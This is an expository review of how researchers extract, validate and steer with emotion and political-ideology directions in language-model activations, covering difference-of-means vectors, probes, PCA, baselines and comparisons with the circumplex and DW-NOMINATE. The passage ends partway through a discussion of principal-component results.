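# How large language models represent emotions and political positions: measuring the geometry and using it to steer outputs

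## Background: activations, directions, and scales for emotion and ideology

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some directions in the space of these numbers correspond to concepts, such as whether a passage is positive or negative, which emotion it expresses, or whether its speaker is on the political left or right. Anyone with access to the network's internals can measure how far a text's activations lie along such a direction, and can add the direction to the activations during generation to change the output. Researchers check these directions against scales from psychology and political science. Psychologists began mapping the meaning of words onto a few numerical axes in the 1950s, and political scientists have computed left-right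 positions for legislators since the 1980s.

### How a transformer carries a vector for each token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and fetches a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token from a table. In Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that recurs in this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. It then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. First a group of attention heads combines information from the current token and the tokens before it. Then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector; both add to it:

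m(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + sum of the head outputs in layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = m(ℓ) + FFN(m(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, and FFN is the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a second table to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward networks have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still starts from the same sum.

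An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies the sum by its own matrices, and adds the result to the residual stream. A head works in a narrow space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Some studies use "activation" to mean the residual stream at some layer, and others use it to mean the output of one head. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion vectors in the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best-known probes on US legislators, from *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025), use the outputs of single heads.

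This architecture is why people look for directions rather than single meaningful numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect the 17th entry of the vector to mean anything by itself. Modern transformers also rescale the stream before each block, so the vector's direction affects the next block far more than its length does.

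### The arithmetic of directions

The usual measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cosine of the angle between them is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, so the angle is about 27 degrees.

Two random directions are usually close to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, unlike in three dimensions. Their cosine has a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096, so a cosine of 0.2 between two concept directions can reflect a real relation. Real activations spread unevenly over the dimensions, however, so cosines that arise by chance are usually larger than this formula gives. Cosines also depend on the choice of origin. Subtracting the average of u and v above, (1.5, 1.5, 2), from both vectors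 leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, −0.5, 0), which have a cosine of −1. Two vectors always give this result, but subtracting the average of a hundred emotion vectors from each one removes what they share and changes every cosine among them.

Cosines between concept directions are evidence of how the concepts are related, but training does not guarantee that they mean anything. Multiplying the final-layer activations by any invertible matrix, and the vocabulary vectors by a compensating matrix, can change the cosines while leaving the output probabilities exactly the same. For this reason, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as surprising that ordinary Euclidean geometry tracks meaning as well as it does.

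The simplest way to obtain a direction is the difference of means. Collect activations on two classes of text, A and B, and subtract:

v = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

An emotion vector is a direction of this kind, with text expressing one emotion as A and other or neutral text as B. When the label is a number and not a class, researchers train a probe, most often a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

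ŷ = w · h + b, with w and b chosen to minimize Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The weight vector w is the direction. The penalty λ matters because, with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred labeled texts, a regression without it can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so we judge the probe only by its score on held-out texts. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the weights of a probe as approximately the difference between class means. For two classes of equal size, the regression weights converge to exactly that direction as λ grows. With a small λ, the two directions can differ, because the regression gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

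Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most,

w₁ = the unit vector w that maximizes Σ(w · (hᵢ − h̄))²

where h̄ is the average vector, and then the axis of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. The researcher decides afterwards what each axis means, usually by correlating it with human ratings.

Steering uses a direction to intervene:

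h′ = h + αv

The model then continues computing from h′. The value of α is hard to interpret on its own because activations differ in size between models and layers. Sofroniew and colleagues report steering strength relative to the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Others scale by the spread of the activations along the direction, and strengths reported in these two ways are not comparable.

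### A hypothesis that can fail

Representing emotions and political positions as directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known wording, from a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-workers, holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They doubt that most of those papers use it as a hypothesis. The claim that all features are linear is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no counterexample could refute the weaker claim that some features are linear. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes it as a family of hypotheses.

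A version that can fail concerns one concept in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. It has three parts. A linear probe predicts the concept on held-out texts. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, does no better; Kim and colleagues adopt these first two parts as their working definition. And adding the direction changes the output as expected, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), following earlier work by Park and co-workers, writes as

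Pr(concept | h + αv) > Pr(concept | h), for α > 0

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) illustrate the second part in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activation on its name. For the largest Llama 2, a linear probe explained 91.1 percent of the variance for places around the world, and a network with 256 hidden units explained 92.6 percent. For places within New York City, they explained 35.9 and 31.2 percent, respectively. The linear form was adequate in both cases, but the activations contained much less information about locations within New York.

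A linear probe can fail because its labels differ slightly from the concept the model represents, even if the model represents that concept linearly. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which looked like evidence for a non-linear code. When the researchers relabeled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent. Probes for labels such as "conservative" or "anxious" could fail for the same reason.

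Researchers only partly understand why directions appear. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* proves, for a simplified model of text, that directions follow from learning the probabilities of next tokens. Lee and colleagues note that the main theoretical results cover only the last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and they list this as an open problem. They also report a finding that frequency in the training data matters. In the models tested, the relation between a country and its capital is linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not. This gives some reason to expect cleaner directions for widely discussed political topics than for obscure ones.

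### From rating scales to a sentiment direction

The idea of describing meaning with a few axes is much older than transformers. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as soft and hard, and looked for the few axes that accounted for most of the ratings. In one early study, 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Osgood's group settled on evaluation (good or bad), potency and activity. Word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns for each word from large amounts of text, revived the geometric view in 2013. Researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This pattern does not hold reliably across analogies. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75 percent of them on one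 test and under 30 percent on a larger one.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) extracted a positive-negative direction from language models' activations on template film reviews. They used five methods, including difference of means, a probe and PCA. In the small model GPT-2, the difference-of-means and probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and no pair of directions fell below 0.72. Removing the direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews by 76 percent, and adding negative multiples of it turned an enthusiastic review negative. But similar directions had different effects. In another small model, the team swapped the value along a direction between positive and negative reviews. This flipped 53.5 percent of the verdicts when they used a direction trained for that purpose,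 and 17.4 percent when they used the difference of means.

### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

The standard map of human emotion has two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sleepy to activated). Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed that emotion words fall around a circle in this plane, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90 and distress at 135, followed by misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment.

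Russell tested the proposal with 28 words. In one study, 36 students sorted the words into those eight categories and arranged the categories in a circle; ten produced exactly the predicted order. The sorting put "happy" at 8 degrees on the circle, "excited" at 49, "tense" at 93, "miserable" at 189 and "calm" at 316. In another study, 34 students grouped the words by similarity, and a scaling program placed similar words close together. The misfit dropped from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but a third dimension reduced it only to 0.053. Direct ratings of pleasure and arousal gave nearly the same picture, and each of the three maps accounted for 94 or 95 percent of the variance in another. The fit was looser when 343 students rated how they felt that day, with two components capturing 45.8 percent of the variance.

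Nearly two decades later, Barrett and Russell (1999) still held in *The Structure of Current Affect* that two dimensions were needed. However, the axes have no single correct orientation. A rival scheme rotates them by 45 degrees, and *There is no happiness in positive affect* argues that the two schemes are complementary descriptions of one structure. A model whose first principal component mixes valence with arousal is therefore still consistent with the circumplex.

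Words in general do not fill the circle either. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* notes that the standard sets of words and pictures tend to form a U or a boomerang, with few items that are both unpleasant and calm or both neutral and highly arousing. A model that reproduces the boomerang may match human ratings better than one that produces a neat ring. Many lexicons add a third axis, dominance, for the sense of being in control. Dodds and colleagues object that dominance is not independent of valence, because the two correlate at 0.72 in ratings of nearly 14,000 words and at 0.49 in a later lexicon of more than 20,000. Russell had excluded dominance as a belief about what causes an emotion or follows from it. The dispute is unsettled, and it affects how much one can infer from a third component in a model.

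Emotions can lie on a circle and still be represented linearly. If valence and arousal are each a direction, emotions that combine them in different proportions will form a ring in the plane the two directions span.

### Left-right positions from roll-call votes

Political scientists need no ratings, because legislators leave a record of votes. DW-NOMINATE, the standard score for the US Congress, starts from a table of who voted yea or nay on what. It places every legislator at an "ideal point" in a space of two dimensions and gives each vote two locations, one for the yea outcome and one for the nay. A legislator's utility for an outcome falls with distance:

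u = β exp(−½ Σ wₖ²dₖ²) + random error

where dₖ is the distance along dimension k, wₖ the weight of that dimension, and β the strength of position relative to chance. The legislator votes for the outcome with the higher utility. An algorithm then searches for the positions that best reproduce the votes. Poole, Lewis and colleagues, in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, stress in describing a sister method that both legislators' and votes' positions come from observed voting alone; nobody codes a bill as liberal in advance. The "DW" version also lets each legislator's position drift in a straight line over time, which puts different Congresses on one scale.

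Scores on the first dimension run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The second dimension captures divisions that come and go, particularly regional and racial ones. Voteview's *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* reports that the positions classify 86.1 percent of individual votes correctly in its Senate scaling. That is 59.1 percent fewer errors than guessing that everyone votes with the majority, which implies that this guess is right about 66 percent of the time. Voteview warns users to multiply the second dimension by its weight, about 0.56 for the Senate, before computing distances.

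*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) describes the main European counterparts. Hix, Noury and Roland applied the same method to the European Parliament and again found that the first dimension is left-right, while the second separates supporters from opponents of European integration. The Chapel Hill survey asks experts to rate parties' positions, so it covers many countries but gives no scores for individuals.

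None of these numbers measures conviction directly. Party discipline and constituents' demands also shape votes, which is why *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* uses the term "ideal point" rather than "ideology score". A probe that predicts DW-NOMINATE perfectly has found a direction for how members of Congress vote, which may differ from what they believe. Most studies also use only the first dimension, so they do not capture positions that do not line up with it, such as left-wing opposition to European integration.

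### Decodable, used, possessed

Three claims about a concept in a model are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that the concept can be decoded from the activations, and a good linear probe establishes only this. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a probe could predict latitude even if the model had one direction for each country and no map. The probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, so the geography would be in the probe rather than in the model. To check for this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a measure where chance is 0.5. The probe still placed the missing countries in roughly the right relative position, though not in the right absolute position, which they count as weak evidence that the model has a map.

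A stronger claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Lee and colleagues insist on separating this claim from decoding, and testing it requires an intervention. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but a large enough push may take the activations outside their normal range, a concern that Tigges and colleagues raise about their own steering test. Removing the direction, or swapping its value between two otherwise similar texts, comes closer to showing that the model normally relies on it. Either kind of intervention needs, at minimum, a random vector of the same length as a control.

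The strongest claim is that the model has the emotion or holds the conviction, and evidence for the other two claims does not establish it. A network that predicts novels and letters needs to track who is frightened in them, and a direction for fear would serve that purpose whether or not the network felt anything. Sofroniew and colleagues find that emotion vectors influence Claude's behavior, but they speak of "functional emotions", which they say do not imply subjective experience. The gap is even clearer for politics, because Kim and colleagues obtained their direction by prompting models to speak as named lawmakers of both parties, so it separates the people a model can imitate. Which side the model takes when nobody assigns it one, and what it would mean for the model to believe in that side, are two further questions.

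## Extracting an emotion direction

To extract an emotion direction by difference of means, researchers choose the source text, the tokens and layer at which to record activations, the baseline to subtract, and whether to remove directions along which unemotional text varies. These choices affect what the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the most detailed procedure, which they used to extract vectors for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

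### Source text

The team gave Claude 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence, and asked it to write 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of topic and emotion. With 171 emotions, that makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent check has bounced takes his gaming console and headphones to a pawn shop. Without the ban, the vector for "desperate" might represent little more than the word.

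Using the same topics for every emotion is just as important. Calm and desperate stories cover the same hundred situations in equal numbers, so the situations largely cancel when one average is subtracted from another. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses groups of six texts that describe the same event in six emotions, subtracts the group's average from each text, and then averages over groups. When every group contains every emotion, this gives the same result as subtracting the overall average at the end. *Emotions Where Art Thou* uses sentences rewritten to express different emotions, which also varies the emotion while limiting changes in content.

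Generated stories have a drawback in that they show emotion as a language model writes it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories from Claude. Of the 300 stories Hollowell checked by hand, all but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the banned word. The labels are therefore accurate, but the stories may still favor stock expressions of emotion such as racing hearts and sweaty palms.

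The main alternative is text that people wrote and other people labeled. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 58,000 English Reddit comments that human raters labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. The commenters chose their own topics, so the vectors for gratitude and anger can also include whatever people tend to be grateful or angry about. The classes also differ greatly in size. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) kept the 36,308 training comments with exactly one label, of which 12,823 were neutral and 39 expressed grief. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. If individual texts vary equally in both sets, an average over 39 comments is about 5.5 times as noisy as one over the 1,200 stories that Claude wrote for each emotion.

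According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), GoEmotions raters were also told to choose "neutral" when they could not clearly assign an emotion, so the neutral class mixes unemotional comments with ambiguous ones. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this class as its baseline. It also reports 211,225 samples in GoEmotions, about 3.6 times the number of comments. Sun and colleagues probably counted each rater's judgment separately, since at least three people rated every comment. If so, a comment on which the raters disagreed can enter the averages for several emotions, even though the study keeps only samples with a single label.

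### Token positions and layer

Sofroniew and colleagues average the activations over all of a story's tokens from the 50th onward, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. This rule cannot work for GoEmotions, whose comments are 3 to 30 tokens long, with a median of 12 (*Cross Domain Emotion Recognition using Few Shot Knowledge Transfer*, 2021). Sun and colleagues instead use only the last token's activation, which can include information from the whole comment through attention but also depends on how the comment ends, for example with a question mark. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average over the whole comment, which dilutes the effect of the ending but includes tokens that come before any sign of emotion.

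Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, because early layers represent the emotional tone of individual words, while later layers take account of context. When a user says they do *not* feel an emotion, the vector for that emotion still activates at the emotion word in early layers, but its activation falls to near zero in late ones. In another test, a user describes a marriage as either "really good" or "really hard" and then announces an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers hardly distinguish the two versions during the announcement, but late layers do.

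Other researchers choose the layer by a score. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, computed the average cosine similarity among 20 emotion vectors at four depths of a 24-layer model. It was 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.41 at layer 18 and 0.93 at layer 24, so Jeong used layer 12. Low similarity means that the vectors differ, but they could differ for reasons unrelated to emotion. Khan and colleagues use a more direct criterion. They choose the layer at which the vectors best identify the emotions of held-out texts from two datasets, GoEmotions and a collection of conversations, scoring each layer by the worse of its two results. They fix the layer before looking at the sentiment labels they later predict, so the choice cannot inflate those results.

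### What to subtract

Activations on any two English texts have a lot in common, so the average for one emotion mostly reflects features of text in general. The two main recipes remove this shared part differently:

Sofroniew and colleagues: v(e) = mean of h over stories for emotion e − mean of h over all emotions

Sun and colleagues: v(e) = mean of h over comments labeled e − mean of h over neutral comments

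Here h is the averaged activation of a story in the first formula and the last-token activation of a comment in the second. The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent relation between two emotions, as an example with three-number activations shows. Suppose the averages are

happy: (5, 2, 3)  sad: (1, 1, 3)  angry: (0, 3, 6)

The mean of the three emotion vectors is (2, 2, 4). Subtracting it gives (3, 0, −1) for happy and (−1, −1, −1) for sad. Their dot product is −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, and their lengths are √10 and √3, so their cosine is −2/√30, or about −0.37. The two vectors point in somewhat opposite directions.

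If we instead subtract the average activation for neutral text, say (1, 2, 1), happy becomes (4, 0, 2) and sad becomes (0, −1, 2). The dot product is 4 and the lengths are √20 and √5, so the cosine is 4/10, or 0.40. Happy and sad now look similar, even though the activations haven't changed. Each new vector equals the old one plus (1, 0, 3), the difference between the averages for emotional and neutral text. Subtracting a neutral baseline leaves this shared component in every emotion vector.

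This helps explain why Jeong found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any of the small models tested. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.32. Jeong concluded that the method used on Claude does not transfer directly to small models. But Jeong subtracted the average over neutral texts, while the Claude study subtracted the average over emotions. Sampling error in a shared neutral baseline also raises the cosines. If there were as many neutral texts as texts for each emotion, and no real differences between any of them, the expected cosine would be about 0.5. Jeong's comparison therefore cannot show that small models lack opposed emotion directions.

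Each baseline suits a different task. A vector for fear relative to neutral text is a reasonable choice for detecting frightened messages among ordinary ones, but it will also respond partly to other emotions. A vector for fear relative to other emotions is better for telling fear from anger. For each of their eight emotions, Khan and colleagues subtract the average of the other seven. This gives the same directions as subtracting the mean over all eight, but makes every vector 8/7 as long.

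### Cleaning with neutral text

Even after subtraction, Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could influence the activation along their vectors. They therefore applied PCA to activations on emotionally neutral transcripts. They kept enough of the top components to explain 50 percent of the variance and removed those components from every emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σ (v · uₖ)uₖ

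where each uₖ is a neutral component of length 1. The idea is that if unemotional text varies strongly along a direction, that direction mostly represents something other than emotion.

Suppose the example has one such component, u = (0, 0.8, 0.6). The happy vector (3, 0, −1) has a dot product of −0.6 with u. Subtracting −0.6 times u leaves (3, 0.48, −0.64), which is perpendicular to u. The sad vector (−1, −1, −1) has a dot product of −1.4 with u and becomes (−1, 0.12, −0.16). The cosine between happy and sad falls from −0.37 to −0.90, because both vectors contained a negative amount of the nuisance component, which made them look more alike than they were. In other cases, removing nuisance components could raise a cosine, so a study should report its cosines before and after the removal.

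The choice of neutral text affects what cleaning removes. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks, without pleasantries. These dialogues can show how activations vary between programming and geography questions, but they contain little of the variation specific to fiction. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) instead uses 250 neutral stories to clean vectors that also come from stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses nine stories per emotion and only 40 neutral stories, so its estimate of the components is rougher.

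The evidence that cleaning helps is modest. In the Claude study, cleaning reduced fluctuations from one token to the next, but the main findings held without it. Hollowell found that it removed 18 percent of the variance of the raw vectors in Gemma. Khan and colleagues compared raw and cleaned vectors throughout and found that cleaning made them better at identifying emotions, but not consistently better at predicting whether a text was positive or negative. They suggest that cleaning may discard useful information about sentiment.

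| Study | Text | Tokens | Layer | Baseline | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 205,200 stories by Claude | average from the 50th | about two-thirds of the way through | mean over 171 emotions | yes |
| Sun and colleagues | GoEmotions, single labels | last | every layer | neutral class | no |
| Khan and colleagues | 7,417 GoEmotions comments | average over all | best on held-out emotions | mean of the other seven emotions | with and without |
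| Jeong, generated text | 10 stories per emotion | midpoint | middle | neutral text | no |
| Jeong, existing text | 3 passages per emotion | last | middle | neutral text | no |

Jeong's two methods show why extraction methods are hard to compare. In all seven comparable cases, the vectors from generated stories were less similar to one another than those from the other method. Jeong attributes this to the model writing the text rather than reading it, but the methods also differ in the number of texts and in the token position, and either difference could have contributed.

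### Checking that the vector tracks the emotion

This procedure produces a vector for any set of labels, including meaningless ones, so the vectors need testing on new text. The simplest test uses held-out examples of the same kind. *Reading Between The Lines* ranked 23 emotion vectors on 40 new stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, compared with 12th by chance. The vectors therefore distinguish the emotions in such stories, but the generated stories could share stylistic patterns that make this easy.

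Sofroniew and colleagues therefore ran their vectors over a large collection of other documents, including web text and real conversations with chatbots. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the right emotion. Hollowell's more detailed analysis of Gemma supports this for whole passages but not for single tokens. For 52.6 percent of the vectors, the token with the highest activation was a number, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Often it was the digit in a placeholder like "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. Random directions peaked on uninformative tokens even more often, about 66 percent of the time, so this is partly a general property of extreme activations. The peak token is therefore poor evidence of what a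 vector represents, and it is better to judge by the surrounding passage.

A second test multiplies each emotion vector by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. This shows which tokens the vector would promote if it acted directly on the output. In Claude, the vector for "guilty" most promotes "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The vector for "sad" promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the one for "desperate" promotes "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The prompt had banned the emotion words from the stories, so the model's representation must link the described behavior to the word.

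The third test used 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. One user has been unemployed for 18 months and has received an eviction notice; another's dog of 14 years died that morning. The team measured the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was also active in all 12 cases, which suggests that the activations at this token partly reflect the sympathetic reply Claude is about to give.

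All these messages still contain words with emotional associations, such as "eviction" and "died". To control for this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. A vector that simply responds to large numbers could show the same pattern. To help rule that out, a second version has the user feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asking for help getting more. Early layers show no systematic difference at the digit that changes. The difference in the "terrified" vector emerges in later layers, which can combine the dose with the drug and the request, and it is largest just before the reply. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the vector must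 be responding to the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated mood.

The vectors could still carry content from the stories, such as pawn shops and fences. To test this, the team added each of 12 vectors to the activations while asking Claude what had just happened. Claude replied that it had no context, sometimes in a tone that matched the emotion, and did not describe events from the stories.

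### Whose emotion the vector represents

In most of these tests, the user's emotion and the appropriate tone of the reply are similar. Sofroniew and colleagues separated them with eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, a user cheerfully dismisses weeks of chest pain. Activations at the colon after "Assistant" correlated with the average activations over the first 20 tokens of the reply at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. With only eight messages, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap suggests that by the colon the model already represents the tone of the reply it is about to write.

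The researchers conclude that the vectors represent the "operative" emotion, meaning the one most relevant to the current phrase or the upcoming text. This can be the user's emotion during the user's message, the assistant's during the reply, and a character's while Claude writes a story. It can also change within a sentence. When a text says that one person is anxious and a friend is calm, and later refers to the friend as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word in later layers.

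To test whether the model also represents the other party's emotion, the team generated dialogues in which the human and the AI each had a randomly assigned emotion. They extracted four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion was measured and whose turn it was. The vectors for the speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the speaker was the human or the AI, and so were the vectors for the listener's emotion. Speaker and listener vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. The same pattern appeared when the team replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, so it does not depend on the assistant character.

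The original story vectors are closer to the speaker vectors than to the listener vectors, so a study that uses only the story vectors could miss much of what the model represents about the other person in a conversation. The listener vectors seem to include a likely reaction to the other person's emotion. For instance, the vector for an angry listener is most similar to the speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". The emotions are arranged in much the same way in both sets. Two sets of vectors can therefore have similar cosines between emotions but point in different directions, so similar geometry does not show that two studies have found the same vectors.

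### The search for a lasting emotional state

A person who has had bad news usually stays sad while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would represent a character's emotion in this way, at every token and whether or not the character expressed it. They generated texts that each begin by describing how a character feels, and then trained a logistic regression to identify that emotion, out of 15, from activations on the character's words. On held-out texts it did much better than the 6.7 percent expected by chance:

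| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe failed on natural documents, which weakens these figures as evidence of a lasting state. The passages with the highest activations had little discernible emotional content, and even those activations were very weak. The team suspects the probe had learned quirks of the generated texts.

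The design of the dataset supports this suspicion. In four of the five conditions, the model that wrote the character's words was also given the character's real emotion, so the wording could have hinted at it. For the neutral topics, the researchers took existing dialogues and added only the opening description. This removed that source of leakage, and accuracy was by far the lowest in this condition. Even there, the probe could succeed because the opening names the emotion and attention can carry that information forward. Accuracy above chance therefore does not show that the model continuously maintains an emotional state.

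The failure also doesn't prove that no such state exists. A linear probe would miss a state that the model represents nonlinearly. The model could also leave the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed, without repeating it at every token.

The same project also extracted vectors from dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another, labelling each dialogue with the emotion the character felt. The resulting vector for anger has a low cosine similarity with the ordinary anger vector. It activates on statements such as "I am not angry", and adding it to the activations tends to make a character deny or evade the emotion. The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors because they appear to represent the act of not expressing an emotion that the situation implies, rather than the hidden emotion itself.

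## Testing the shape of the emotion space

The arrangement of 171 vectors of several thousand numbers each can't be seen by inspection, so researchers compute summaries, such as the cosine between every pair, and ask which simple arrangement would produce them. Four candidate arrangements recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in where they place calm emotions. All four put joy far from grief and fear near panic, so most plots look compatible with any of them.

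| Arrangement | Where serenity would lie | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | in a group with similar emotions | groups that change with the algorithm's random start |
| Two straight axes | wherever its valence and arousal put it | much variation outside the plane of the two axes |
| Circle | on the rim, as far out as excitement | emotions near the center, or long empty stretches of rim |
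| V-shaped curve | near neutral, at the point of the V | emotions that are strongly pleasant or unpleasant but calm |

Some of these can be true at the same time. A circle and a V are both patterns within the plane formed by two axes, and any of the last three could contain clusters.

### Clusters with soft borders

The usual clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts vectors into a number of groups chosen in advance. It places one center per group at random, assigns each vector to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Sofroniew and colleagues used ten groups. One contained joy, excitement and elation, another contained sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third contained anger, hostility and frustration. But k-means would also return ten groups if the vectors were spread evenly, so plausible groups are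 weak evidence that the vectors form separate clusters.

Rerunning the algorithm from different starting points is a better test. Hollowell did this 50 times on the vectors from Gemma 2 27B and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The average was 0.686 and the lowest was 0.467. "Infatuated", "embarrassed" and "bored" were among the words that changed groups most. Close neighbors were more dependable. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, and on average about three-quarters of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors shared its group. That share was 95 percent in the anger group but 28 percent in a small group of words for fatigue. The vectors therefore have dense regions, but the borders between them are partly arbitrary.

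*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) plots its emotion vectors, which form compact, well-separated clusters. Each cluster consists of several vectors for the same emotion, so the plot shows that repeated measurements of one emotion agree, but not that different emotions fall into separate families. The clusters also line up from anger and disgust through a neutral region to joy and trust, which suggests an axis of valence.

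### Two axes from principal components

PCA gives the most direct test for axes, because it uses no ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first component captured 26 percent of the variance among the 171 vectors and the second captured 15 percent (27 and 14 in some of their plots). If the vectors pointed in unrelated directions, each component would capture roughly 0.6 percent. The first component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones.

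To check this reading, the team used valence and arousal ratings that people had given in a 1977 study. Forty-five of its words also appear among the 171. Positions on the first component correlated with valence at r = 0.81, and positions on the second with arousal at r = 0.66. Forty-five words leave a wide margin of error. The standard approximation transforms r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√42 ≈ 0.154

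Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives 95 percent intervals of 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal. The second component could therefore share between about a fifth and nearly two-thirds of its variance with human arousal ratings.

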